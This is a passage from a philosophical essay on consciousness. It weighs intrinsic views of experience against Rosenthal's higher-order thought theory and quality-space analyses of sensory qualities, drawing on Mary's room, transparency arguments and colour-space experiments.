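If seeing red revealed the whole nature of its quality to Mary, as the thesis of revelation holds, the argument from introspection would be complete. But the quality could not then be neural, since Mary knew everything about the neurons involved before she saw red. Physicalists such as Papineau must therefore hold that Mary can see red without discovering the quality's whole nature. Once they accept that the quality has a hidden neural nature, they cannot rule out a hidden relation merely because Mary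 notices none. A philosopher who takes the qualities of experience to be non-physical can keep the thesis of revelation. Someone who says that experience reveals only part of a quality's nature can keep a weaker version of the thesis, but the rest of that nature might then be relational.

Others reject the assumption that Mary learns anything about the world. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, David Chalmers notes that philosophers who analyse experience by its function typically deny that she gains knowledge, or hold that she gains only new abilities. She might, for example, become able to recognise red things by sight.

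Rosenthal complains that those who appeal to Mary are evasive about what she learns. On his view, we are aware of a quality by comparing it with others. Mary's first red is a hard case for him because she has only blacks, whites and greys to compare it with. He concedes that it might seem to her almost like a sensation from another sense. But it differs from her greys in being saturated, and a series of stimuli, each slightly more saturated than the last, could lead from grey to red. This may show how a scientist could place Mary's red among the colours, but it does not show that Mary has to notice its place to know what seeing red is like.

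Part of revelation's appeal comes from the idea that we can learn about sensory qualities only by having them, which Rosenthal rejects. If your friend groans and clutches his jaw, you can know that he is in pain, and the state you know about is of the same type as the one he feels. You rely on the pain's connections with its causes and with behaviour. Rosenthal argues that these connections are part of the nature of pain, because they are highly reliable and we often explain what a thing is by what it tends to do.

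Rosenthal is right that first-person access has no monopoly on knowledge of mental states, but Mary could already tell from people's behaviour that they were seeing red, and she still seems not to have known what it was like. A defender of first-person access can grant that others know *that* someone is in pain, and claim only that one must have felt pain to know what it is like. The defender can also deny that causes and effects are part of pain's nature, but Rosenthal asks for a reason that does not presuppose the intrinsic view. Our failure to find these causes and effects by introspection is not such a reason, since the dispute is over whether introspection reveals everything about pain's nature.

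### Why awareness would seem direct

Even without revelation, our failure to notice a relation might be some evidence that there is none. The strength of that evidence depends on whether we would notice the relation if it existed. Someone who glances around an empty room can tell that it contains no piano, but not whether there is wiring in the walls. A familiar face seems to have its familiarity in the features themselves, although being familiar consists in a relation to past meetings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* describes sensory qualities as "apparently monadic or nonrelational", meaning that they seem to belong to one thing alone, as the familiarity of a face also does.

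The higher-order theory implies that we would not usually notice the relation. Suppose that a toothache is conscious because the subject has a thought that they are in pain. On Rosenthal's theory, this thought is itself conscious only if the subject has a further thought about it, which rarely happens. So the subject is aware of the ache but not of the thought that makes them aware of it. Rosenthal allows that this awareness may rest on inference or some other mental step, as long as the subject is unaware of that step. The ache will then seem to be simply there.

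Something similar happens when you recognise your friend's toothache. You rely on his groans and the way he holds his jaw, but you seem to just see that he is in pain. In *The 'of' of Intentionality and the 'of' of Acquaintance*, Rocco Gennaro takes a view close to Rosenthal's. He thinks the unreflective self-awareness that Jean-Paul Sartre described is best understood as an unconscious representation, not as a kind of acquaintance.

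Rosenthal also claims some support from history. Philosophers from Aristotle to Kant, he says, spoke of our being conscious *of* our mental states, in a way that seems to us unmediated, rather than of the states themselves as conscious. He suggests that people began to call the states conscious in the late nineteenth century, when belief in unconscious mental states became popular. The older usage is weak evidence about the nature of experience, but it suggests that one can describe consciousness as a relation and still take its apparent directness seriously.

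Defenders of acquaintance can reply that an unnoticed thought might explain why we are aware of no intermediary between ourselves and a pain, but not why the hurting itself seems to be present. Rosenthal answers that a state is conscious just in virtue of its seeming to the subject that they are in it, so there is nothing more to explain. To someone convinced that the hurting is present in awareness, this will sound like a denial of what they wanted explained. The underlying disagreement is about whether there is more to a felt pain than seeming to be in pain.

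The defender can also reply that the awareness in question is not an unconscious thought. Giustina treats awareness of one's own experience as itself conscious, and as part of what it is like to have the experience. But introspection does not easily settle the matter in her favour. She acknowledges that some philosophers deny that such inner awareness exists, and she assumes it without fully defending it.

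We may well notice relations to other sensory qualities, however. Rosenthal points out that we usually say what an experience is like by comparing it with others. He also notes that two very similar hues may be indistinguishable when we see them one after the other but easy to tell apart side by side. He takes this to show that we are aware of qualities comparatively. But we also judge the lengths of two sticks better when they lie side by side, and each stick has its length without the other. Comparison may therefore help us notice a quality that does not depend on the comparison.

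### What we find when we look

The argument assumes that introspection acquaints us with features of our experiences. In *The intrinsic quality of experience*, Harman (1990) denies this. He was defending functionalism against three objections: that we are directly aware of intrinsic features of experience that functionalism cannot account for, that a person blind from birth could know the functional role of visual experience without knowing what it is like to see red, and that two people's colour experiences could be inverted relative to each other. He thought all three rest on confusing the properties of an experience with those of the object it represents.

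Harman imagines Eloise, who is looking at a painting of a unicorn. She can attend to the pattern of paint that makes it a painting of a unicorn. But when she looks at a tree, she cannot attend to any "mental paint" that makes her experience one of seeing a tree. The colours she experiences all seem to belong to the tree and its surroundings. Harman predicts that readers who look at a tree and try to attend to intrinsic features of their experience will find only features of the tree, including how it relates to their viewpoint.

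The distinction between a representation and its object does not by itself establish Harman's conclusion. Demircioglu (2020), in *Harman on Mental Paint and the Transparency of Experience*, observes that a painting can share a property with what it depicts, even though a painted unicorn has four legs and the painting has none. For example, a painter may use white paint for a white unicorn. An experience of red might likewise be red in some sense. Harman therefore needs his prediction about attention to be true, and to hold for experiences of things other than trees.

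Blurred vision seems to be a counterexample. When short-sighted people put on their glasses, they think their vision has become sharper, not the objects around them. If you press the side of one eyeball, you can see a line of print twice without it seeming that the page has two lines. On the face of it, a person can notice something about an experience besides the properties of its object, though some representationalists have replies to these cases. Block adds the experience we have with our eyes closed in daylight, which is easy to attend to even though it is hard to say what object it represents.

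The toothache also raises a difficulty for Harman. When we attend to an ache, our attention goes to the tooth, much as Eloise's goes to the tree. But we find hurting in the tooth, where a dentist would find only decay. Philosophers such as Tye argue that a pain represents something about the body, while others doubt that it represents anything.

Even if Harman is right that we will find only features of the tree, his argument does not refute the intrinsic view. On Daniel Stoljar's reconstruction in *The Argument from Diaphanousness*, Harman's prediction supports the claim that we become aware of our experience by attending to what it represents, which seems to imply that we are not *directly* aware of any intrinsic features of the experience. Stoljar points out that experiences could still have such features, and that we could be aware of them indirectly. He argues that we must be aware of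 our experiences in some way, because someone who could imagine exactly the scene they now see would still know whether they were seeing it or imagining it.

Harman's argument thus threatens the inference from introspection to intrinsic character, but it does not show that the character is not intrinsic. If the red that Eloise finds belongs to a tomato, we can infer nothing about her experience from the fact that the red seems non-relational. The argument also limits what a relational theorist can claim from introspection, because if Eloise is directly aware only of the tomato, she is not directly aware of a higher-order state either.

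### The burden of proof

Rosenthal argues that we should treat the idea that consciousness is built into sensory quality as a theoretical claim, not a datum. In his view, its only apparent support is the supposed lack of any other way to know about qualities. He adds that in every other field, most investigators strongly resist inferring what a thing is from how we know about it. The defender can say that experience is a special case because it consists in how things appear to someone. But treating experience as a special case needs an argument, and repeating that we notice no relation does not supply one.

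How much the intrinsic theorist has to prove also depends on what counts as the experience. Stoljar distinguishes the local brain state that comes and goes with an experience from the brain's total state at the time. The claim that phenomenal character depends only on the total state is modest, and functionalists can accept it. He calls the claim that it depends only on the local state "a wild empirical speculation". A person cannot tell by attending to a toothache which of these states the toothache is.

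The most natural evidence for the intrinsic theory is the conviction that an experience cannot appear to its subject unless it exists. Giustina reports that most theorists share this conviction. It counts against theories that allow awareness without an existing object, but her own relational theory is consistent with it.

The relational theorist also has a claim to prove, because explaining how awareness could seem direct without being direct does not show that it is indirect. Rosenthal's explanation requires thoughts we are normally unaware of, and the evidence for them must come from something other than introspection.

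## The higher-order analysis

Higher-order theorists posit thoughts about one's own mental states to explain how conscious states differ from unconscious ones. When you look at a tomato, you enter a first-order state with the sensory quality red. This state can already guide your hand to the tomato and help you tell it from a lime, but on the theory there is not yet anything it is like for you to be in it. You then form a thought that you are seeing red. You don't notice this thought or how you came to have it, but it makes you aware of yourself as seeing red. Your perception is now conscious, and there is something it is like for you to see the tomato.

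The perception keeps the quality it had, but you now seem to yourself to be seeing red. Weisberg (2020), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, lists the conditions Rosenthal places on the higher-order thought. It must occur at roughly the same time as the perception, and it must be an assertion, since merely wondering whether you are seeing red would not make you aware of seeing it. It must refer to you, so its content is something like "I, myself, am seeing a red ball". It must also pick out the particular red, which Rosenthal thinks it can do by how that red resembles and differs from other colours.

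### The transitivity principle

Rosenthal offers higher-order thoughts as the best explanation of the transitivity principle. The full principle, which Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) state in an encyclopedia entry, is that a mental state is conscious when its subject is aware, in the appropriate way, of himself or herself as being in that state.

The word "appropriate" excludes awareness that seems to the subject to come from inference or observation. If a trusted friend tells you that you are jealous, you may believe it while the jealousy remains unconscious. But the restriction applies only to inferences the subject is aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who unconsciously notices the spring in their step and unconsciously infers that they are cheerful. On Rosenthal's view, their cheerfulness is then conscious. The awareness must also be of *oneself*.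 If you could sense your neighbour's toothache directly, that would not make it a conscious toothache.

Common sense supports one half of this principle. Most people would not call a pain conscious if the person who had it was wholly unaware of being in pain. So awareness seems necessary for a conscious pain, but it does not follow that awareness makes the pain conscious. People always notice a very loud noise in a quiet room, but their noticing it does not make it loud. A pain might likewise be conscious in itself and cause its subject to be aware of it. Weisberg and Rosenthal observe that first-order theorists, who explain consciousness without appealing to awareness of one's own states, rarely deny that people are aware of their conscious states. First-order theorists disagree with higher-order theorists about whether this awareness explains why the states are conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal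 treat the whole principle as a datum for any theory to explain, but there is little reason to treat anything more than the necessity of awareness as a datum.

Fred Dretske rejected even that claim. In his example, someone looks carefully at a pattern of thirteen spots, and later at the same pattern with one spot missing, and notices no difference. Dretske concludes that the person saw the extra spot consciously, because they were looking at it in good light, yet they are unaware of any difference between the two experiences. Weisberg replies that we can be aware of an experience without being aware of everything about it. A host can greet thirteen guests at one dinner and twelve of them at the next without realising anyone is missing. Similarly, the person in Dretske's example could have been aware of seeing the extra spot without being aware that it made the difference, so the example does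 not refute the principle.

### Regress and circularity

If the thought that makes a perception conscious had to be conscious itself, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end. Rosenthal avoids this regress by holding that the thought is usually unconscious. It becomes conscious only in introspection, when you deliberately attend to your perception of the tomato, and the further thought this requires is normally unconscious too.

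It can also seem circular to explain consciousness as consciousness *of* one's mental states. Weisberg replies that "conscious" applies both to people, who are conscious *of* things such as tomatoes, and to mental states, which are simply conscious or not. According to the theory, a state is conscious because its subject is conscious of it, and being conscious of something is a kind of representation, which can occur without consciousness. For example, a word flashed too briefly for people to see consciously can speed up their responses to a related word.

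Both replies assume that an unconscious thought can make its subject aware of something. But we would ordinarily say that people were unaware of the word that flashed up. If representing a word unconsciously does not make them aware of it, a higher-order theorist needs to explain why representing a perception unconsciously makes them aware of the perception. The theorist can reply that "aware" and "conscious of" have more than one sense. A mouse that stays in its hole because it perceives a cat is in one sense conscious of the cat, whether or not its perception is conscious. If the theory uses "aware" in this undemanding sense, it is neither circular nor regressive. However, the common-sense case for the transitivity principle relied on the ordinary meaning of "aware", so it now gives the theory little support, and the theorist must defend the theory by what it explains.

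### What the analysis explains

David Armstrong, who revived the higher-order approach in the 1960s, used the example of absent-minded driving. A driver deep in conversation may suddenly realise that they have been aware of almost nothing on the road for several miles. Yet they must have seen the bends and the red lights, or they would have crashed. Similarly, people with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the primary visual cortex, seem to be blind in part of their visual field, but they are remarkably accurate when experimenters ask them to guess whether a grating there is horizontal or vertical.

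If a perception of red can be conscious on one occasion and unconscious on another, being a perception of red is not what makes it conscious. Higher-order theorists say that the perception is conscious only when the subject is aware of it. They can say the same about desires and emotions, which most people accept can be unconscious.

The driver example is weak evidence, since the driver may have seen the road consciously and forgotten it at once. Blindsight is harder to explain this way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses open to a first-order theorist. One is that the state in blindsight lacks the fine detail of a perception and is more like a belief. Another, from Block and Tye, is that it is like something to have the perception, although the person has no access to it. Robert Kirk suggests that conscious perceptions are available to belief and thought,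 whereas unconscious ones are available to guide movement. This is a serious rival to the higher-order analysis, because it explains the same contrast without requiring people to represent their own mental states. If blindsight involves real perceptions with sensory qualities, it shows that a quality is not enough for consciousness, but not that the missing ingredient is higher-order awareness.

Gennaro, in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes an argument by Rosenthal that would favour higher-order awareness in particular. Many philosophers agree that introspecting a perception involves a conscious thought about it, and that no such thought accompanies an unconscious perception. An ordinary conscious perception seems to lie between these cases, so it should be accompanied by something between a conscious thought and no thought, namely an unconscious thought. But this assumes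 that the three cases differ in the same respect. An ordinary lit room lies between a dark room and a lit room that someone is photographing, but this doesn't mean that someone is photographing it to a lesser degree.

A more distinctive merit of the analysis is that none of its ingredients is conscious by itself. If an explanation of consciousness included a conscious ingredient, we would still have to explain what made that ingredient conscious. Rosenthal replaces one very hard problem with two that look more manageable: how unconscious states have sensory qualities, and how one mental state can represent its subject as being in another. But this is an advantage only if the ingredients together are sufficient for consciousness, which Block doubts.

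Rosenthal answers such doubts by pointing out that wines taste different to people after they learn new concepts in a wine-tasting course. He infers that applying concepts to our experiences changes what they are like, and that this makes it plausible that thoughts about our experiences are responsible for their being like anything. But "oaky" describes a wine, not an experience of wine, so learning to apply it may change how someone perceives the wine without giving them any new thought about their perceptions. And even if the new concepts did apply to experiences, a thought might alter what an experience is like without being the reason it is like anything.

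### Perception, thought or disposition

Locke described consciousness as "the perception of what passes in a Man's own mind". Armstrong and William Lycan developed this idea into a theory of inner perception. On their view, when you see a red tomato, your visual system scans the tomato and a further mechanism scans your perception of it. This produces a second perceptual state, which represents you as having an experience of red. One attraction of the theory is that an inner perception could represent the exact shade you experience, even though we can see many more shades of red than we have words or concepts for.

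Nobody has identified an organ of inner sense, however, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that the comparison with perception may be little more than a metaphor. Each outer sense has its own qualities, such as colours or smells, but when we attend to our seeing of a tomato, we find no extra quality belonging to an inner sense. Defenders can reply that inner perceptions are usually unconscious, so we should not expect to find their qualities. This explains why introspection does not reveal an inner sense, but gives no reason to believe in one. Peter Carruthers adds that a mechanism able to represent visual experience in full detail would have to be almost as complex as the visual system itself, and that it is hard to say why it would have evolved.

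In 2001 Lycan gave a short argument for the higher-order approach, which Gennaro sets out in steps. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. If a mental state is conscious, its subject is aware of being in it.
2. What someone is aware of is the intentional object of their awareness, meaning what the awareness is about.
3. A state can have an intentional object only by representing it.
4. Therefore, to be aware of a mental state is to represent it.
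5. Therefore, a conscious state is one that another of the subject's mental states represents.

The last step needs a further premise, because a conscious state might represent itself. Lycan himself later rejected step 2. He and Sauret argued in 2014 that we become aware of our mental states through attention, and that attention selects a state without representing it, much as a spotlight picks out an actor without depicting him. Lycan also gave up the theory of inner perception. Step 2 leads from the transitivity principle to a theory about representations, so if awareness of one's own states need not represent them, the principle could be true and the higher-order analysis false.

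Rosenthal's theory needs no inner sense organ, and the thoughts it posits need no sensory qualities. A thought can also easily represent a perception as one's *own*, as the transitivity principle requires. The main difficulty is how much these thoughts would have to represent. If you look down at a city from a tower, you seem to be conscious of trees, roads, moving cars and the colours of the sky all at once. On Rosenthal's theory, this would require either a great many thoughts or a few immensely complicated ones.

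Weisberg replies that we are conscious of less detail than we suppose. People are surprised to discover how little they see away from the centre of their gaze, and we can be aware of a pile of coloured books without making out the colour and shape of each. Comparative concepts such as "lighter than" also allow thoughts to distinguish shades we have no names for. These points make it much easier for higher-order thoughts to account for the detail we are conscious of, but they apply best to the edges of vision. Someone absorbed in a Van Gogh seems to be conscious of many colours and textures at the centre of attention.

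Thoughts about seeing and feeling may also be too sophisticated for infants, who surely have conscious pains. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, cites evidence that in early infancy the brain has unusually few synapses in frontal areas relative to sensory ones. He thinks higher-order thoughts probably depend on frontal areas, so newborns may have few or none. Weisberg argues that the thoughts could be very simple, since a creature might need only a basic way to distinguish itself from its surroundings and pick out its own sensory states. Low frontal activity does not rule out such simple thoughts, but nobody has shown that newborns have them.

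Carruthers's earlier theory avoids the overload by requiring only that a perception be *available* to cause a higher-order thought, for example because it is in a short-term memory store that the mind's system for thinking about mental states can draw on. The whole view from the tower could be available in this way without you having any thought about your experience. Rosenthal objects that if you are merely disposed to think about something, you are only potentially conscious of it. A moment ago you could have become aware of the feeling in your left foot, but you probably weren't.

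Carruthers answers that what a mental state represents depends partly on what other systems in the mind can do with it. If a system that understands experiences can use your perception of green, then the perception already represents both green and *seeming* green. The awareness is therefore actual, even if the further thought is only potential. According to Gennaro, Jehle and Kriegel reply that Carruthers now explains the difference between conscious and unconscious states purely by their functional roles, as first-order theorists do. Their point seems right. If a perception can be conscious without any actual thought about it, Carruthers has to show why it must be available to thoughts about *experience*, when Kirk requires only that it be available to thought.

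### Whether "what it is like" implies awareness

Nagel held that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, and he added that it must be like something *for* the organism. Higher-order theorists rely heavily on the word "for". They argue that if you were in no way aware of being in a state, being in it could not be like anything for you.

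Charles Siewert points out that when we say people are aware of something, we usually mean something in the world, not one of their own mental states. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that it doesn't matter which use is more common, because the principle rests on how we ordinarily distinguish conscious from unconscious states. But Siewert's observation bears on that distinction too. We would naturally describe the absent-minded driver as unaware of the road, and a first-order theorist can accept this description without mentioning awareness of perceptions.

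Stoljar (2016), in *The Semantics of 'What it's like' and the Nature of Consciousness*, argues that sentences about what something is like describe "affective relations" between events and individuals, or roughly, how an event makes someone feel. On his analysis, a mental state is conscious if it is part of the state's nature that its subject feels some way in virtue of being in it. This condition does not mention awareness of the state. For example, there can be something it is like for a hiker to be dehydrated even if the hiker is unaware of being dehydrated.

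Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that Nagel's phrase does not *entail* the transitivity principle, and say only that the principle is a good interpretation of it. Gottlieb (2020), in *Replies to Commentators*, observes that many higher-order theorists have claimed more, and that some treat the phrase as entailing their theory. He now tends to think that the phrase should be used only to point to the phenomenon. If he is right, neither side can use the phrase as evidence.

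They also offer a counterexample. An unconscious anxiety may darken your mood because it is anxiety, and so make you feel a certain way, though there is nothing it is like for you to be in it. They conclude that Stoljar must require the subject to be aware of the feeling, which brings back the transitivity principle. But Stoljar can say that the anxiety *causes* the dark mood, and that only the mood is by its nature a way of feeling. His analysis then correctly counts the mood as conscious and the anxiety as unconscious. A successful counterexample would have to be an unconscious state that is itself a way of feeling, and whether such states exist is part of the dispute.

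The hiker example does not refute the higher-order theory either. The hiker is unaware of being dehydrated but probably aware of feeling thirsty and weak, and a higher-order theorist can say that dehydration is like something for them only because of that awareness. Farrell (2020), in *Commentary On Gottlieb's 'Verbal Disputes'*, helps to locate the disagreement by distinguishing a perception's being like something for you from there being something it is like for you to *have* the perception. The first may suggest that the perception appears to you in some way, and thus that you are aware of it. First-order theorists say that the second is possible without any such awareness, and the grammar of the phrase gives no obvious reason to think them wrong.

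Gottlieb argues in *Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness* (2018) that the dispute over the transitivity principle is merely verbal. An exchange between Block and Weisberg lends this some support. Block accused Weisberg of abusing the notion of what-it's-like-ness, and Weisberg (2011) accepted the charge but maintained that the higher-order theory accounts for the sense that matters. According to *The Consciousness Paradox* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Block distinguishes ambitious higher-order theories, which try to explain phenomenal consciousness, from modest ones, which explain a different kind of consciousness. Only the ambitious kind conflicts with the intrinsic view of phenomenal character, and that conflict is not merely verbal, because two people could use "what it is like" in the same way and still disagree about whether a toothache goes on hurting while the person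 who has it is too absorbed in a film to be aware of it.

### Smiling a smile

Someone can accept that we are aware of all our conscious experiences and still deny that this awareness is a further state. Block reports Ernest Sosa's view that the first claim is trivial. We experience our experiences just as we smile our smiles and dance our dances, and nobody supposes that smiling requires a second act directed at the smile. Sosa distinguishes this minimal awareness from *noticing* an experience, which he thinks conscious experience does not require. Block agrees that noticing is unnecessary. He says a mouse may be conscious of some cheese without being conscious of the visual sensations that represent the cheese.

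Awareness in Sosa's minimal sense cannot explain why some perceptions are conscious and others are not. The absent-minded driver has a perception of a red light in the way that one smiles a smile, yet the perception seems to be unconscious. Sosa could reply that the driver's perception is not an experience, and that only experiences can be experienced. But the comparison with smiling doesn't explain what makes some perceptions experiences. Block would look for the answer in the biology of the brain.

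The comparison is more effective against Lycan's argument. It describes a sense in which we are aware of every experience even though no mental state represents the experience. Higher-order theorists therefore cannot derive their theory from the transitivity principle just by analyzing the phrase "aware of". They have to show that we are aware of our conscious states in a richer sense than Sosa's.

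### Rocks and livers

Alvin Goldman asked why thinking about a perception should make it conscious, when thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious. If the answer is that perceptions have a special feature that rocks lack, perhaps that feature makes them conscious and the thought is irrelevant.

Rosenthal and Lycan reply that a perception, unlike a rock, is a mental state. Weisberg admits that this reply needs more support, and finds some in the content of the higher-order thought, which is a thought that one is *oneself* in a certain state rather than simply a thought about an object. This answers the rock objection because, although you can think that you are seeing or wanting something, it is unclear what it would mean to think that you are in a rock state.

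Requiring that a higher-order thought be about oneself, as oneself, does not explain why thinking about a liver state fails to make it conscious, since someone with jaundice can think "I, myself, am metabolizing bilirubin slowly". Weisberg suggests that the difference is causal. Our perceptions trigger thoughts about themselves that seem immediate, whereas our livers do not, so we learn about them from doctors and blood tests. That is true of ordinary people, but Block's biofeedback patient knows the state of their liver without inference. If immediacy were the only thing missing, the patient's liver state would become conscious, and Block assumes that it would not.

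Rosenthal can give a better answer, since he denies that a thought changes the state it is about. The patient would be directly aware of being in a certain liver state, and whether to call that state "conscious" would be a decision about how to use the word. But this doesn't explain why it is like seeing red for you when you think that you are seeing red, while the patient's thought about bilirubin, though just as immediate and just as much about themselves, would presumably not be like having any sensation. The only remaining difference is that the thought about seeing red ascribes a state with a sensory quality. Rosenthal therefore needs an account of sensory quality on which merely representing oneself as being in a state with the quality red could be enough for it to be like seeing red.

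## Quality spaces: analysing sensory qualities by their relations to one another

On Rosenthal's view, your perception of a tomato is conscious because you think that you are seeing red, so he has to explain what quality this thought ascribes to the perception. He can't define the quality by what it is like to see red. That would be circular, because he uses the thought to explain what the perception is like, and the quality to explain what the thought is about. The definition would also leave out unconscious perceptions, which he thinks have the same qualities as conscious ones.

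Berger and Brown observe in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that if Rosenthal left mental qualities unanalysed, conscious experience would consist in awareness of features that seem as hard to explain scientifically as the intrinsic qualities his opponents posit. He therefore adds a second, independent theory, on which mental red is the property of a visual state that enables someone to tell red things from things of other colours. Quality-space theory turns this idea into a way of identifying every quality a person can have.

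### From stimuli to qualities

Rosenthal begins with the smallest differences a person can perceive. Two stimuli are one just noticeable difference (JND) apart for a person at a given time if that person can tell them apart, but could not if they were physically any closer. People's responses vary near this limit, so experimenters count two stimuli as distinguishable if the participant tells them apart on a certain proportion of trials, such as half. The participant need not say anything, since a trained animal can also reveal a JND by responding differently to the two stimuli.

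To map a person's colour vision, an experimenter could start with any coloured sample and change it gradually until the person notices a difference. The new sample is a neighbour of the old one, one just noticeable difference (JND) away, and the experimenter can repeat the procedure from there. Because colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness, each sample has neighbours in several directions, and the map needs three dimensions. In some directions, the series reaches a boundary of the space when a further change produces something the person cannot perceive. The distance between two samples is the number of JNDs between them.

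So far the map orders samples, not sensations. Rosenthal then argues that nobody could tell two samples apart by sight if both produced the same mental quality. Samples that differ on the map must therefore produce different mental qualities, and the same map can order those qualities too. Mental red is closer to mental orange than to mental green because fewer JNDs separate red samples from orange ones than from green ones.

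A quality space need not match a physicist's ordering of the stimuli. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, gives the example of weights. We can barely distinguish 50 grams from 51, but at 100 grams we need a difference of two grams. Physically different stimuli can also share a place in the space, as when a mixture of red light at 620 nanometres and green light at 530 looks the same as yellow light at 580. Visible wavelengths form a line with red and violet at opposite ends, but the hues we experience form a circle, because red shades into violet through purples that no single wavelength produces.

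The same procedure separates the senses. A colour and a sound are never one JND apart, since no small change would make them hard to distinguish. So Rosenthal can assign colours and sounds to different spaces without mentioning what seeing and hearing are like.

One technical difficulty is that a person may be unable to tell sample A from B, or B from C, and yet be able to tell A from C. If indistinguishable samples always produced the same quality, A and C would have to produce the same quality. Rosenthal responds by representing each quality as a tiny region instead of a point, and letting the regions overlap. He accepts that this makes the boundaries between qualities statistical.

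The step from samples to sensations matters more for the dispute about intrinsic character. Even if qualities differ wherever a person can discriminate, a quality may be more than its place on the map. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, note that a believer in intrinsic qualities can agree that each experience has a unique place. A house's map coordinates are also unique to it, but they do not make it a house. Rosenthal thinks that qualities and discrimination are tied too closely for us to understand either without the other. A believer in intrinsic qualities would also expect a close tie, because we presumably tell things apart by the qualities they produce in us.

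### Similarity and the brain

The philosopher Austen Clark's rival version of the theory builds the space from similarities between the qualities, without mentioning stimuli. In *A Theory of Sentience* (2000) he suggests that we could at best define orange as something like a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow, and more similar to either than to turquoise. To build such a space, researchers ask people which of two samples is more like a third, for many sets of three. They then use a statistical technique, multidimensional scaling, to arrange the samples so that the distances between them fit the answers.

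Rosenthal admits that this is much more practical than his own method, since nobody would have time to map a whole colour space one JND at a time. But he objects that judgements about one's own sensations are a poor foundation for a theory of what qualities are. An experimenter can present the same sample twice, but cannot ensure that it produces the same quality twice. In two experiments he cites, people were slower and less accurate at matching how colours looked to them than at matching the colours of the objects. Judgements of similarity also become vague when the colours are far apart. Orange is plainly more like red than like green, but it is hard to say whether red is more like turquoise or forest green.

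Lyre replies that JNDs yield only comparisons between pairs, and that we need similarity ratings to put experiences in order. But comparisons between pairs can also establish an order. If a person can just tell A from B and B from C, and A and C are two steps apart, then B lies between them. It is less clear whether the number of steps is a good measure of how similar two colours are. Clark notes that the distances between neighbouring stimuli vary, whereas Rosenthal thinks there is no better measure of similarity than the number of JNDs.

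The choice also affects how much of the space a quality depends on. If similarities define qualities, each quality depends on all the others. Fink and colleagues accept this and infer that people with red–green colour blindness experience *every* colour differently from other people, because their whole colour space has a different structure. Lyre similarly concludes that as people age and stop hearing the highest pitches, a pitch that once sounded high may come to sound very high, though they seldom notice because the whole range has shifted.

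Rosenthal calls such holism unfounded. He holds that a quality depends only on its neighbours, because it is whatever enables a person to tell one stimulus from those barely different from it. But the neighbours are qualities too, and depend on neighbours of their own. The reference to a particular *stimulus*, which Clark leaves out, keeps the definition of one quality from depending on every other quality in the space.

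Fink, Kob and Lyre call their own position neurophenomenal structuralism. It combines the claim that an experience's place in a structure makes it the experience it is with the claim that the brain mirrors this structure. Many different neural states may underlie the same experience, so they expect a many-to-one mapping *h* from neural states to experiences that preserves the relevant relations. For a relation *R* between neural states and the corresponding relation *S* between experiences:

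R(a₁, …, aₖ) ⇒ S(h(a₁), …, h(aₖ))

For example, if the neural states for red and orange are closer together than those for red and green, the experiences should be too.

Fink and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Brouwer and Heeger (2009), who showed people eight colours of equal lightness, spaced evenly around a ring in a standard colour space, and recorded activity in their visual cortex with a brain scanner. In area V4, the patterns of activity for the eight colours also formed a closed ring in the right order. The patterns in the primary visual cortex, V1, did not, even though they predicted more accurately which colour a person was seeing. In the motion area MT+, the patterns were arranged at random. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the neural basis of colour experience, and that V1 probably processes colour at an earlier stage.

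The experiment supports using structure to find the neural basis of experience. But an intrinsic theorist such as Papineau, who thinks similarities between experiences go with similarities in the brain, would predict the same result. Lee and Fink, in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, distinguish "methodological" structuralists, who think science can reveal only the structure of consciousness, from "ontic" structuralists, who think there is nothing to consciousness besides structure. The evidence from V4 fits the methodological view. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, argues that researchers can map quality spaces onto neural ones without a strong holism about qualities, assuming only that relations are enough to tell the elements of each space apart. Lyre himself defends the stronger claim that phenomenal character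 is relational.

### How a thought picks out a place

A quality space is meant to explain how perceptions represent colours as well as how they differ. Berger and Brown put the condition as follows:

A sensory state represents a perceptible property ⇔ its place among sensory states corresponds to the property's place among perceptible properties.

On the quality-space account, a state with the quality mental red represents the red of a tomato because mental red has the same place among mental colour qualities as red has among the colours of objects, near orange and far from green. The account therefore implies that no creature could perceive only one colour, which is possible in principle on the many other theories that say a perception represents red because it stands in the right causal relation to red things.

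A perception cannot represent as much as a thought can. You can think that something is *not* red, and infer from its being red that it isn't green. A state with the quality mental red can represent red mistakenly, but it can't represent red as absent, and nothing follows from it. The higher-order thought must therefore use concepts to represent the quality. It represents you as being in the kind of state that people are in when they see something red, and it can do so more or less specifically. According to Berger and Brown, the thought that you are seeing crimson makes for a different experience from the thought that you are seeing red. Rosenthal infers that the way a colour appears to you usually corresponds to a larger region of the quality space than the quality that lets you discriminate it.

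Berger and Brown argue that this makes Rosenthal a kind of representationalist, because on his theory phenomenal character consists in representing oneself as being in states that represent colours. Rosenthal has resisted the label, holding that qualities represent colours only because they enable us to discriminate them, so discrimination is more basic. Berger and Brown answer that the best explanation of why mental red enables us to discriminate red things is that it represents red. On both views, a state has its quality because of its connections with other states and with stimuli, so the dispute makes little difference to whether the quality is intrinsic.

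The account explains why the liver patient's thought, in Block's example, ascribes no sensory quality. A state of the liver has no place among the qualities people use to tell things apart. But the account does not explain why there should be something it is like to represent oneself as being in a state that does have such a place.

### Reversing a quality space

Philosophers have long wondered whether two people could agree in everything they say and do about colours while one experiences red the way the other experiences green. Berger and Brown report that such undetectable inversion is impossible on Rosenthal's view. Rosenthal gives two reasons against it, one about the shape of the quality space and one about its link to perception.

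Take five cards, numbered 1 to 5 from dark grey to light grey, each one JND from the next. The distance between cards *i* and *j* is |*i* − *j*|. Now reverse the series by replacing each number *i* with 6 − *i*, so that 1 changes places with 5, and 2 with 4, while 3 stays where it is. Every distance remains the same:

|(6 − i) − (6 − j)| = |i − j|

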